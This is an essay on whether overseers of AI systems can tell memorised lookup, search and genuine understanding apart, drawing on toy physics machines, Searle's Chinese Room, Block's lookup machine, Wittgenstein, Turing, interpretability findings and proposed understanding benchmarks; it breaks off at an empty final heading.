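# Can Oversight Tell Search-Based Competence from Understanding in AI Systems?

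## Three ways to get a right answer, and why an overseer cares which

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions about medicine, law, mathematics and engineering, and an overseer has to decide which answers to rely on. The overseer may be a doctor, a company's safety team, a regulator or another program. Usually the overseer has a record of how often the system was right on a set of test questions, but the record doesn't show how the system got its right answers. The system may have stored them, or it may have tried many candidates and kept what worked. Or it may have some grasp of how the parts of its subject depend on each other, which is roughly what philosophers and psychologists mean by understanding. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether an overseer can tell these three apart, and about whether anyone needs to.

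### Three machines and a falling stone

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured falls (one second, two seconds and so on) and gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. It gets 76% on the same test. The formula can score lower than the table because it ignores air resistance, whereas the table records real falls through air.

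The table has no entry for 2.5 seconds, so LOOK-UP has nothing to return for that time, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. A programmer could patch LOOK-UP to draw a straight line between the neighbouring entries, which (ignoring air resistance) are 19.6 metres at two seconds and 44.1 at three. The patched program would give 31.9 metres, which is more than a metre off. It would also no longer be pure lookup, since the patch relies on distance changing smoothly with time.

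Neither machine searches, though a good deal of modern AI does. So add a third, SEARCH, with no table and no formula. Given 2.5 seconds, it generates candidate distances from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 10 centimetres, applies a scoring rule to each and keeps the winner. Suppose the scoring rule is an actual experiment: a robot drops a stone from each height and records how far the fall time lies from 2.5 seconds. After about a thousand drops, SEARCH returns something close to 30.6 metres. (If someone writes the formula into the scoring rule instead, SEARCH gives the formula's answers, errors about air included, and then it seems fair to say that the law was in the machine all along.)

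The three methods need very different resources. LOOK-UP needs storage and the labour of filling it. An entry for every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds means a thousand measurements, then another thousand for feathers and another thousand for the Moon. SEARCH needs computing time, or in this case drops. Each extra decimal place multiplies the candidates by ten, and a question with three unknowns, each with a thousand possible values, has a billion candidates. SEARCH can use fewer drops by dropping the stone from 50 metres, checking whether the fall takes too long, discarding half the range and repeating. About ten drops are enough, but this works only because a higher drop always takes longer, which is already part of the law. EQUATION needs almost no storage or computing time, but physicists took until the seventeenth century to find the law.

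The machines also fail in different cases, which is the main reason an overseer should care which one is giving the answers. LOOK-UP fails visibly, when it has no entry for the question. EQUATION fails where its simplification stops holding. For a ten-second fall the formula gives 490 metres, but a person who jumps from an aircraft falls much less than that, because drag grows with speed. The formula gives no warning of the error, but anyone who knows that it ignores air resistance can predict which cases will be bad. SEARCH fails when its budget is too small to reach a good candidate, which more computing power can fix. It also fails when the scoring rule is wrong, and more computing power may then do harm, because a longer search is more likely to find a candidate that scores well but is false.

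An overseer who had only the two published scores would pick LOOK-UP over EQUATION, and that would be the right choice if every future question concerned a time in the table. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on every fact about the machines but disagree about what those facts are evidence of. Dr Benchmark holds that understanding consists at least partly in test performance, so LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding and favours EQUATION, because its inner structure captures how distance depends on time.

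### Understanding and knowing facts

Philosophers who study knowledge have argued over a similar contrast in people. A person can know a fact in isolation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, one can know that it is raining and know very little about why, or about what rain is. Understanding seems to require connections between facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who has memorized many textbook facts. It is easy to imagine this student knowing a lot and understanding little, but much harder to imagine someone understanding a lot and knowing little.

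Philosophers disagree about what role the connections play in understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding is grasping explanatory and similar relations across a large body of information. Khalifa, in *Must Understanding Be Coherent?*, grants that people who see more connections understand better, but attributes this to their beliefs being closer to scientific knowledge, the kind that comes from comparing rival explanations and could not easily have been false. Elgin, in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, requires a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact and supports non-trivial inference, but she allows the network to contain falsehoods. Her best-known example is Copernicus's theory that the Earth circles the Sun in a perfect circle. The orbit is an ellipse, so a central claim was false, but the theory still greatly improved understanding compared with the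 one it replaced. If Elgin is right, the missing air friction does not disqualify EQUATION.

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives the account of understanding that is easiest to turn into a test. A driver finds all the gauges in a car dead, and the mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. The driver now has excellent reason to believe that the switch caused the failure, but may have no idea how a switch could do that. More testimony may not help, since a student can accept every line of a proof on a teacher's word and still miss why the theorem holds. Following the philosopher James Woodward, Grimm proposes that the driver and the student lack the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions, which means anticipating how a change in one factor would change another. A mechanic with this ability can make sense of unfamiliar kinds of engines.

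One such question is how far the stone would fall in two seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.6. Given the new value, EQUATION calculates 3.2 metres. LOOK-UP needs a new table, and SEARCH needs a robot on the Moon. However, a version of EQUATION with 9.8 fixed in its code could not use the new value until a programmer changed the code.

That complication is typical, because understanding comes in degrees. The driver does grasp that the gauges would have worked with a good switch, and Grimm has some sympathy with the objection that this is already a shallow understanding. *Explicating objectual understanding*, a paper on what it is to understand a whole subject, proposes separate scales for how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person's commitment to it is. On scales like these, EQUATION does well on use and less well on fit with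 the facts, while LOOK-UP, despite its higher score, has no theory to use.

Kvanvig and Grimm also disagree about whether someone can understand a subject by luck without knowing it. Kvanvig imagines a reader who happens to pick up the one accurate history of the Comanches on a shelf of bad ones. He thinks the reader understands the subject without strictly knowing it. Grimm replies that people tend to credit the reader with both understanding and knowledge if the source is good, and with neither if it is bad. He concludes that understanding is a kind of knowledge. An overseer who sides with Grimm has a reason to ask how a system became competent, as well as what it can do now.

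### Scores, shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Cognitive scientists follow the linguist Noam Chomsky in separating performance, the score on a test, from competence, the general capacity that the testers hope to learn about. A low score can hide competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. For an overseer, the opposite error of inferring competence from a misleadingly high score is usually more serious, and common practice in AI research encourages it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) complains that researchers often report results on benchmarks, the field's standard sets of test questions, as if they were general capabilities.

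One way to score well without the competence is to use a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers in the training data but is not what makes them right. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays from a large public benchmark, with the X-rays removed. The model could use only cues in the wording of the questions and regularities in how the benchmark's makers had put it together. On test questions absent from its training, it still outscored all the leading image-reading systems in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, also did well without images, keeping on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six other benchmarks.

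The blind model passed a test on new questions because they came from the same source as the training questions and carried the same cues. Researchers call such cases held-out. "Out of distribution" is a stronger term for inputs of a kind that rarely or never occurred in training. If a system's data on the falling stone cover two seconds and three, a fall of 2.5 seconds is only held-out, while a falling feather or a fall on the Moon is out of distribution. EQUATION handles the 2.5 seconds and the Moon but gets the feather badly wrong. The X-ray model would presumably fail if a doctor uploaded a film and asked, "Anything wrong here?"

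An overseer can run only a finite number of tests but has to rely on the system in cases they didn't cover. When a hospital approves a system, it will be used on next year's patients, none of whom were in the test. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with EQUATION. Suppose it has predicted well in a vacuum. Does it understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum? More tests narrow the question but don't settle it, and for any finite list of tested times, somebody could build a table that matches EQUATION on every one.

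### What an overseer has to go on

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, and it is more useful when the overseer chooses questions to test a rival explanation. A single question about 2.5 seconds separates LOOK-UP from EQUATION, while a hundred more questions from the table would not. Withholding the X-ray is a similar test, because if the answers hardly change, the system was not using the image.

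The computing time behind an answer is evidence too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines search as a process that starts from an input x and moves through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, choosing each step based on the state before it, and halts at the first state that passes a stopping test. Both the path and the number of steps depend on the input, so SEARCH should take longer on harder questions, while LOOK-UP and EQUATION take about as long for one time as for another. If the overseer limits computing time, SEARCH should get worse and the other two should stay the same. I would not rely on this evidence alone, though, because a system that works out an answer step by step from a law it has grasped also takes longer on hard questions. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as search and rank it above "comprehension", their term for learned associations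 between words, which is much less than what philosophers mean by understanding.

An overseer may also look inside the system. Opening the program of any of the three toy machines shows whether it uses a table, a formula or a loop. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists of many numerical weights with no labels to show which method it uses. Chen and colleagues warn that the methods for reading a network's inner representations work only under limited conditions and can mislead.

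The overseer can instead check the answer itself, regardless of where it came from, for example by dropping a stone from 30.6 metres and timing the fall. This works equally well on all three machines. For a single answer it is the best evidence available, provided that a check exists and the harm from a wrong answer would outweigh the burden of checking. But it provides no evidence about the next answer, which needs its own check.

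Real systems mix all three ways, often within one answer. A language model may recall a formula word for word, try several approaches to a problem and carry out one of them understanding why it works. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores reflect a combination of memorized text, generalization between familiar examples and reliance on surface patterns. The mixture also shifts with training. Nwadike and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain style and may need real work to solve a fourth. After ten thousand such problems, it may need only pattern completion to solve the next one, although that problem is no easier. Many commercial products also pass each question to one of several models or tools behind a single name, so an overseer may not know which system produced the answer.

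How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on what one thinks understanding is and how much it matters. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) thinks that debates about whether AI systems understand often depend less on experimental results than on philosophical assumptions like these. Four positions matter most here. Some hold that understanding depends on what happens inside a system, so the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses entirely from stored replies, has none. Others, in the tradition of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Alan Turing, hold that understanding shows in what a system can do and requires nothing further inside it. A more recent proposal, from Daniel Wilkenfeld, identifies understanding with compression, the ability to get a lot out of a short description, whose length one can count in bits. Still others think the overseer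 should drop the word "understanding" and ask only whether the system is reliable in the conditions where people will use it.

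## The view that understanding depends on what happens inside

Many philosophers hold that whether a system understands depends on how it produces its answers. Dr Decode took the same side in preferring EQUATION to LOOK-UP, even though EQUATION scored lower. On this view, two systems could give the same answers to every possible question even though only one of them understood. If that is right, good answers may be evidence of understanding, but understanding does not consist in giving them. The two best-known arguments for the view, published in 1980 and 1981, each describe an imaginary set-up that answers as well as a person but apparently understands nothing.

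### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle was responding to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program could work out the answer from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that a program like this literally understands the story.

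In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines doing a program's work by hand. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he hands back answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises. The first is that if running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run it without understanding Chinese. The conclusion is that running a program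 is not enough for understanding.

The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, and he is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. Searle answers by having the man memorize everything and do all the calculations in his head, so that he can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, yet he still has no idea which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle also objects that the reply would attribute understanding to too many things. Under some description the man's stomach processes information too, and nobody wants to say that it understands anything.

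Memorizing the rules may not help Searle as much as he thinks. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the AI pioneer John McCarthy calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Jekyll might understand Chinese even though Hyde doesn't, if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. In an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if someone put personal questions to the room in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not be about Searle or draw on his memories and beliefs, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about any mind the program might create. This doesn't prove that such a mind exists. Searle is right that passing the test doesn't prove that the system understands, but his critics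 have taken away his main reason for being sure that it doesn't.

Even if the argument works, it is of little use to an overseer. Searle thinks no program, however good, is enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their shapes, whereas understanding comes from the causal powers of brains or of something with equivalent powers. He allows that Martians might have such powers with a different chemistry. By that standard, LOOK-UP, SEARCH and EQUATION all understand nothing. Anyone who hopes to tell a stored table from a model of the subject needs an argument on which some programs are better than others.

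### Block's conversation machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible. A program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist so convinced its creator's secretary that she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and considers a stronger definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

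He then describes a machine that has this capacity. A person could type an enormous but finite number of strings of sentences within an hour. A team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up. Block calls the device a string-searcher, but it is a case of lookup, because a reply to the exact conversation so far is already on the tape.

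The argument has four steps:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge types for an hour, just as an intelligent person can.
2. The machine has no intelligence.
3. So two systems can share this capacity although only one of them is intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not what intelligence consists in, and how a system produces its replies matters too.

Nobody could store so many strings, but Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be logically possible.

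The argument depends mostly on its second step. Block thinks it obvious that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and who looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method. In a note, though, Block adds that the machine's basic fault is its elementary processing, not copying. He says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy from.

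McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, attacks this step. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then turn the program into a table by computing its replies in advance, without any person composing them. McDermott argues that the table is an optimized version of the program, so anyone who grants mental states to the program should grant them to the table too. He thinks the table looks stupid only because people concentrate on the trivial routine that reads it. A defender of Block can answer that the thinking happened while the procedure was computing the replies, and that the table only records it. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If he is right,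 the first step is false, and the machine's linguistic behaviour never matched a person's.

People sometimes compare language models to Block's machine. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that the comparison is not literally true. Language models memorize some of their training text word for word, but they can memorize only a limited amount, and they produce text that was not in the training data. Models are first trained to predict the next word, but Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that this is all they do, because the training goal doesn't determine what methods a model develops to meet it. So Block's argument gives no reason to think that language models lack understanding, though it does give a reason to look at how they work before deciding.

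### A model of what depends on what

Block says his machine lacks "richness" of information processing. He suggests that this richness may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but wishes he could say more. Philosophers of understanding give more detailed accounts. Grimm holds that a person who understands knows how one thing depends on another, as the mechanic knows how the gauges depend on the switch. Michael Strevens holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it, and Khalifa also ties understanding to knowledge of explanations. On all three accounts, a person who understands must have something in mind that matches the structure of the subject.

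These accounts are about people, and philosophers usually take knowledge to involve true belief. Whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial, so Chen and colleagues propose dropping that requirement. A machine would need to represent the relevant causes or explanations, whether or not it believes them. EQUATION has such a representation in its formula, which makes distance depend on the square of time, so that doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP's entries may roughly follow the same pattern, but nothing in the machine represents the pattern itself. Understanding still comes in degrees on this account. A model that includes Newton's laws is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

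In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) develop such an account for language models. They start from the idea that to understand is to grasp connections, and describe three tiers of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, has an internal "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature is a direction in the space of the network's activity, and it responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. When researchers raised the feature's activity far above its normal level, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge.

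State-of-the-world understanding connects features in ways that reflect how things happen to be, and at its best it keeps up with changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and keeps track of whose disc is on which square.

Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule that unites them. For example, a small network learned to add numbers "modulo 113", which means starting again from zero on reaching 113, as a clock does at twelve. So 55 + 71 makes 126, which becomes 13. A complete table of such sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The network first memorized the sums it had been given, but after much more training it could also do sums it had never seen. It had learned to represent each number a as a rotation of a/113 of a full turn around a circle. It added two numbers by combining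 their rotations, using rules from trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A rotation of 55 steps followed by one of 71 goes once around and stops at 13, so the network didn't need a separate step to subtract 113. Researchers have since found circuits with similar geometry in full-sized language models, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that detects when a line of text is nearly full.

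The middle tier is rather broad, since it includes isolated facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. A student who has memorized a textbook knows many such facts. Only principled understanding clearly resembles what Grimm, Strevens and Khalifa have in mind. Beckmann and Queloz do argue that the addition circuit meets most of the conditions that philosophers place on explanatory understanding. They treat the circuit's wide scope, consistent use and simplicity as a substitute for justification, which a representation without belief would otherwise seem to lack.

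They also stress that a single model can use memorized text, crude rules of thumb and general principles side by side. On their account, an overseer should therefore ask which mechanism produced the answer to a particular sum, and whether the same mechanism will handle the next one, rather than whether the model understands arithmetic.

### What the view implies for search

Block also considered search. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had argued that the job of intelligence is to keep a search from exploding in size, as it might if each further step in a problem multiplied the work by ten. Intelligence might then be the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block first responds that this concedes his point, since it adds a condition on what happens inside. He also thinks the condition classifies some systems wrongly. Some variant of his tape machine may meet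 it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough to finish the task. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not meet it, because human thinking may also work only on problems that are short enough.

The accounts based on dependence relations suggest instead that a searching system's understanding depends on whether it represents the structure of its subject, however many candidates it tries. The version of SEARCH that drops stones from a thousand heights represents nothing about how height and time are related. It relies on the falling stones for every result, much as Jones relied on the grandmasters for moves. The version that halves the range each time represents the fact that a higher drop takes longer. The version with the formula in its scoring rule represents the same law as EQUATION but uses it wastefully. All three versions could return the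 same distance for 2.5 seconds, but on this view they would have very different amounts of understanding.

People who hold this view could still disagree about real cases. Suppose one program proposes mathematical proofs, another checks them, and a proof passes after ten thousand failures. The checker represents the rules of logic but not where to look for a proof. The proposer may be good at choosing where to look, or it may be close to guessing. Does either program understand the theorem, or do they understand it only together? The second answer is the systems reply again, and it matters in practice because an overseer who accepts it should not expect the proposer to do well without the checker.

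They could also disagree about what a good sense of where to look consists of. A system that finds a proof in fifty attempts, where blind search would need billions, must be using some regularity in the subject. One philosopher may call that a partial model, while another may suspect a shortcut that happens to work on the theorems tried so far. Counting the attempts can't settle this, because either would keep the number small. Searle would say that neither program understands anything.

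### Idle structure and the human standard

A programmer could type the formula for falling objects into LOOK-UP's code as a comment, which the computer ignores. The law would then be inside the machine, but it would be absurd to say that the machine now understands falling. Chen and colleagues describe a human version of the problem. If someone regularly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, people would hesitate to say that person understands it, even if a scan showed that the law was encoded in their brain.

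The usual response is to require that the structure affect behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz accept a feature as a representation only if it helps cause the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This is why it matters that forcing the bridge feature changed what Claude wrote. Whether researchers can reliably establish such a causal role in the networks behind current products is a separate, experimental question. Because the requirement brings behaviour back into the account, Chen and colleagues ask whether it tacitly adopts the rival view that understanding is an ability. It does so only in part. A structure with no effect on behaviour no longer counts, but two systems with the same behaviour can still differ in what causes it, and Block's argument requires only that. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks it is enough to find the right pattern somewhere in a network.

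A second worry is that the view takes human thinking as the measure of all understanding, a charge of chauvinism that Block anticipates. Suppose people meet Martians who behave just as humans do, trade with them, enjoy Martian films, and then discover that Martian minds work very differently. It would be crude to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent, and Block's position doesn't imply it. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, the one his machine uses, is not intelligent, which leaves room for many others that are.

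The reply protects Block's position, but it leaves an overseer with very little to look for. The dependence accounts do better because they take their standard from the subject matter. The network's method of rotating points around a circle fits the structure of modular addition, even though few people add that way. In practice, researchers can still apply a human standard. They tend to look for concepts they already have, and they may miss a sound model that a network has built from unfamiliar ones. They may also compare machines with an idealized human who never relies on rules of thumb, a habit that Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Real people switch between principles and shortcuts too, so finding shortcuts in a network doesn't show that it has no understanding at all.

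Some philosophers think understanding also requires a certain history or conscious experience. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Sessions with a different woman, Alex B., would have left the therapist in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met her. If it understands Alex and not Alex B., the difference lies entirely in the past, and no examination of the therapist's behavior or internal state could detect it. Training records might help, but philosophers disagree about what they would have to show. Some think a language model is connected to strawberries through the people who wrote about them, while others think it would need senses of its own or an intention to communicate. Conscious experience is even harder to check, because there is no widely accepted way to measure it. It may also be the wrong thing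 to measure. Even if nobody can build a good inner model of love without having felt it, the understanding could still consist in the model.

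## The view that understanding is shown by what a system can do

Some philosophers think that to understand a subject is to be able to do certain things with it. On their view, an examiner who has established that a student has these abilities has established that the student understands. Examiners test for understanding of mechanics in this way when they set problems, ask for explanations and change the conditions to see whether the student can adapt. Holding this view doesn't commit these philosophers to trusting test scores as Dr Benchmark does, because an ability extends to cases that nobody has tested. LOOK-UP could score well on problems about Earth and still be unable to solve the same problems for the Moon, because it has no entries for them.

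### From a number series to the imitation game

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a man who watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly exclaims that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply written 41 and found it easy. Wittgenstein argues that none of these experiences is the understanding itself. The man could think of the formula without being able to use it, and he could continue correctly without any formula. For Wittgenstein, "understands" is closely related to "can", and understanding resembles mastery of a technique.

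Another pupil in the book learns to keep adding two and does so correctly up to 1000. He then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and believes he is carrying on as before. No one could have predicted this from his earlier answers. Looking inside his mind might not have helped an overseer either, because he may have had the words "add two" in mind all along and taken them to mean adding four after 1000. A person still has to apply a rule they have in mind, and how they apply it shows how they understand it.

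Alan Turing was less interested in what understanding is than in finding a question people could settle, so in 1950 he proposed replacing "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a machine could do well in the imitation game, now called the Turing test. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In a 1952 radio discussion he added that a jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real person, so that it couldn't always answer "machine" without thinking. Turing treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a machine might think and still be bad at imitating people.

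Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses two comparisons to explain what divides Turing's supporters from his critics. A cold has a hidden cause, so a child who wants to miss school can fake the symptoms. But if Pietro has just chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say that he is only pretending to be fluent. Searle and Block think intelligence is like having a cold, while Turing's supporters think it is like being fluent in Italian.

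### Which abilities?

People show fluency in a language by conversing, but it is less obvious what someone who understands falling objects or car engines should be able to do. Grimm's "what if things had been different?" questions come from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), a book about explanation. Woodward held that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened on the factors it mentions. Later philosophers took the range of such questions a person can answer as a measure of their understanding.

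A weight bobbing on a spring is a simple case. One full bob takes time T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. Someone who can use the formula can say that a spring four times as stiff would halve the time. Asking what would happen if the spring broke is a harder question, because the formula has no term for that. It tests whether the person knows where the formula stops applying.

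Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, gives a longer list in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose again that a car's gauges are dead because the ignition switch is bad. For Hills, a driver who understands why must correctly believe that the switch is the reason, and must also be able to do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why the gauges are dead;
2. explain it in the driver's own words;
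3. conclude from the bad switch that the gauges will be dead;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as what a blown fuse would do to the radio;
5. give the right explanation on learning that the gauges are dead;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case, such as a dead radio.

A driver who had memorized a short speech about switches could manage the second, third and fifth. The fourth and sixth are harder to fake because they concern cases that the speech doesn't cover. They are also close to Woodward's questions, but Hills requires more, since a person could predict the effect of every change and still be unable to put an explanation into words.

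Henk de Regt's account comes from the history of physics. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities that make it easier for them to use, which depends partly on their own skills. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the wording of his test for intelligibility, which is that scientists must be able to "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of the theory "without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist who thinks of gas as moving molecules can see, without using numbers, that heating a gas in a sealed container will make the molecules speed up and hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure.

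De Regt requires this because applying a theory takes judgment. A physicist has to decide what to leave out and which approximations are safe, and someone who can't foresee roughly what the theory implies will decide badly. The same is true of computer simulations. De Regt and colleagues describe astrophysicists who simulated a black hole tearing a star apart and found that a bubble of gas formed around the black hole, which would explain the visible and ultraviolet light telescopes detect. To understand the result, the astrophysicists need to see how their assumptions led to the bubble. Some do this by picturing the star's evolution, and others prefer a long derivation.

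The test is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for intelligibility, and de Regt designed it for mathematical theories. It also fits people better than machines. Exact calculation is slow for a person, so a physicist who foresees the result without it must have some feel for the theory, but a computer may do the same calculation in a microsecond. If a language model answers that the pressure will rise, it may have reasoned about molecules, calculated the pressure or repeated a textbook, and the answer would look the same in each case.

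EQUATION shows how far these accounts differ. It can answer many what-if questions about times and gravity, but it can only calculate exact answers and can't explain anything. It therefore does fairly well on Woodward's questions, meets few of Hills's conditions and fails de Regt's test. Failing that test doesn't show that EQUATION lacks understanding, because passing it is sufficient for understanding but not necessary. An overseer who wants predictions about new cases could ignore the missing explanations, but they would matter to a hospital that needs its doctors to question a system's advice.

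Some philosophers who tie understanding to practice think that having an ability is not enough for understanding. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, points out that people with sharp eyesight can do something that others can't, but they don't understand more. A radiologist who can spot tumours in X-rays, by contrast, has learned a skill through deliberate practice and has some control over its use. Stuart thinks practical understanding requires skills for which the agent deserves credit, and that no current or near-future algorithm has such understanding. This may be right about credit, but an overseer is deciding whether to rely on an answer. Stuart's remark that a better skill is more robust to changes in the environment is more useful for that decision, because an overseer can check robustness without deciding who deserves credit.

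### A benchmark for scientific understanding

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron and colleagues, including De Regt, use the ability view to plan an exam. They argue that teachers rarely judge a student's understanding by its underlying mechanism, and they see no reason to hold machines to a different standard. In their framework, how well an agent understands a phenomenon depends on how completely it represents the phenomenon, how well it can explain it, and how many relevant what-if questions it can answer correctly.

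Each part has its own type of question. *What*-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. *Why*-questions ask for explanations, and the useful ones often contain a comparison that textbooks don't make. An examiner might ask why a treatment helped one patient rather than another, or why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. *W*-questions are Woodward's, and include the questions about the stiffer spring and the broken one. An agent's score is a weighted count of its correct answers.

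A reviewer suggested that w-questions alone would be enough. Barman and colleagues reply that such a test would give a score of zero both to an agent that knows nothing and to one that can explain a phenomenon but can't yet reason about variations of it. They want experts in each field to write the questions, repeat the tests and limit how far the answers spread on the internet. They would also include questions that nobody can answer yet. If later research confirmed a machine's answers to these, that would show the machine had understood something new.

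The framework's first condition mentions a representation, which is in some tension with the paper's claim that understanding requires no particular kind of internal representation. In practice, the exam does not test for one. An agent that answers the what-questions from a database on the internet gets full marks for them, as intended.

The exam could also measure teaching. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues, proposed that a machine understands a theory if it can pass its understanding on to a human student. A referee questions the machine and the student separately, and the machine passes if the referee can't tell whose explanations are better. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher may have a bad student, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. They would test the teacher separately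 and give the student two exams with different questions, one before the lessons and one after.

Some of the same researchers have begun to build such an exam for fundamental physics. *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes multiple-choice questions, derivations with a single correct result, and programming tasks, such as picking out the rare particle collisions that produce four top quarks. Experts rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the ratings serve as the measure of understanding. The researchers argue that nobody can consistently solve difficult derivations without working through at least some of the steps.

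That seems reasonable for people, but difficulty for a person is a poor guide to how a machine got the answer. A derivation that takes a graduate student a week may be in a paper that the machine has stored, and Barman and colleagues admit it is hard to tell whether a language model is recalling a solution. The programming tasks allow one prompt and no later revisions, which stops an outside program from trying a thousand versions and submitting the best, but a model can still search internally by trying many approaches before it answers.

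What-if questions are also harder to mark outside physics. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) presents 220 such questions, of which 79 concern the humanities and social sciences and 28 cross from science or technology into society. Because most what-if questions about history have no agreed answer, each question in the set has its own marking scheme instead of a single correct conclusion. The examiner then has to judge whether an answer is well reasoned, which is difficult because a fluent system may be good at making its answers sound well reasoned.

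### Regenerating what was deleted

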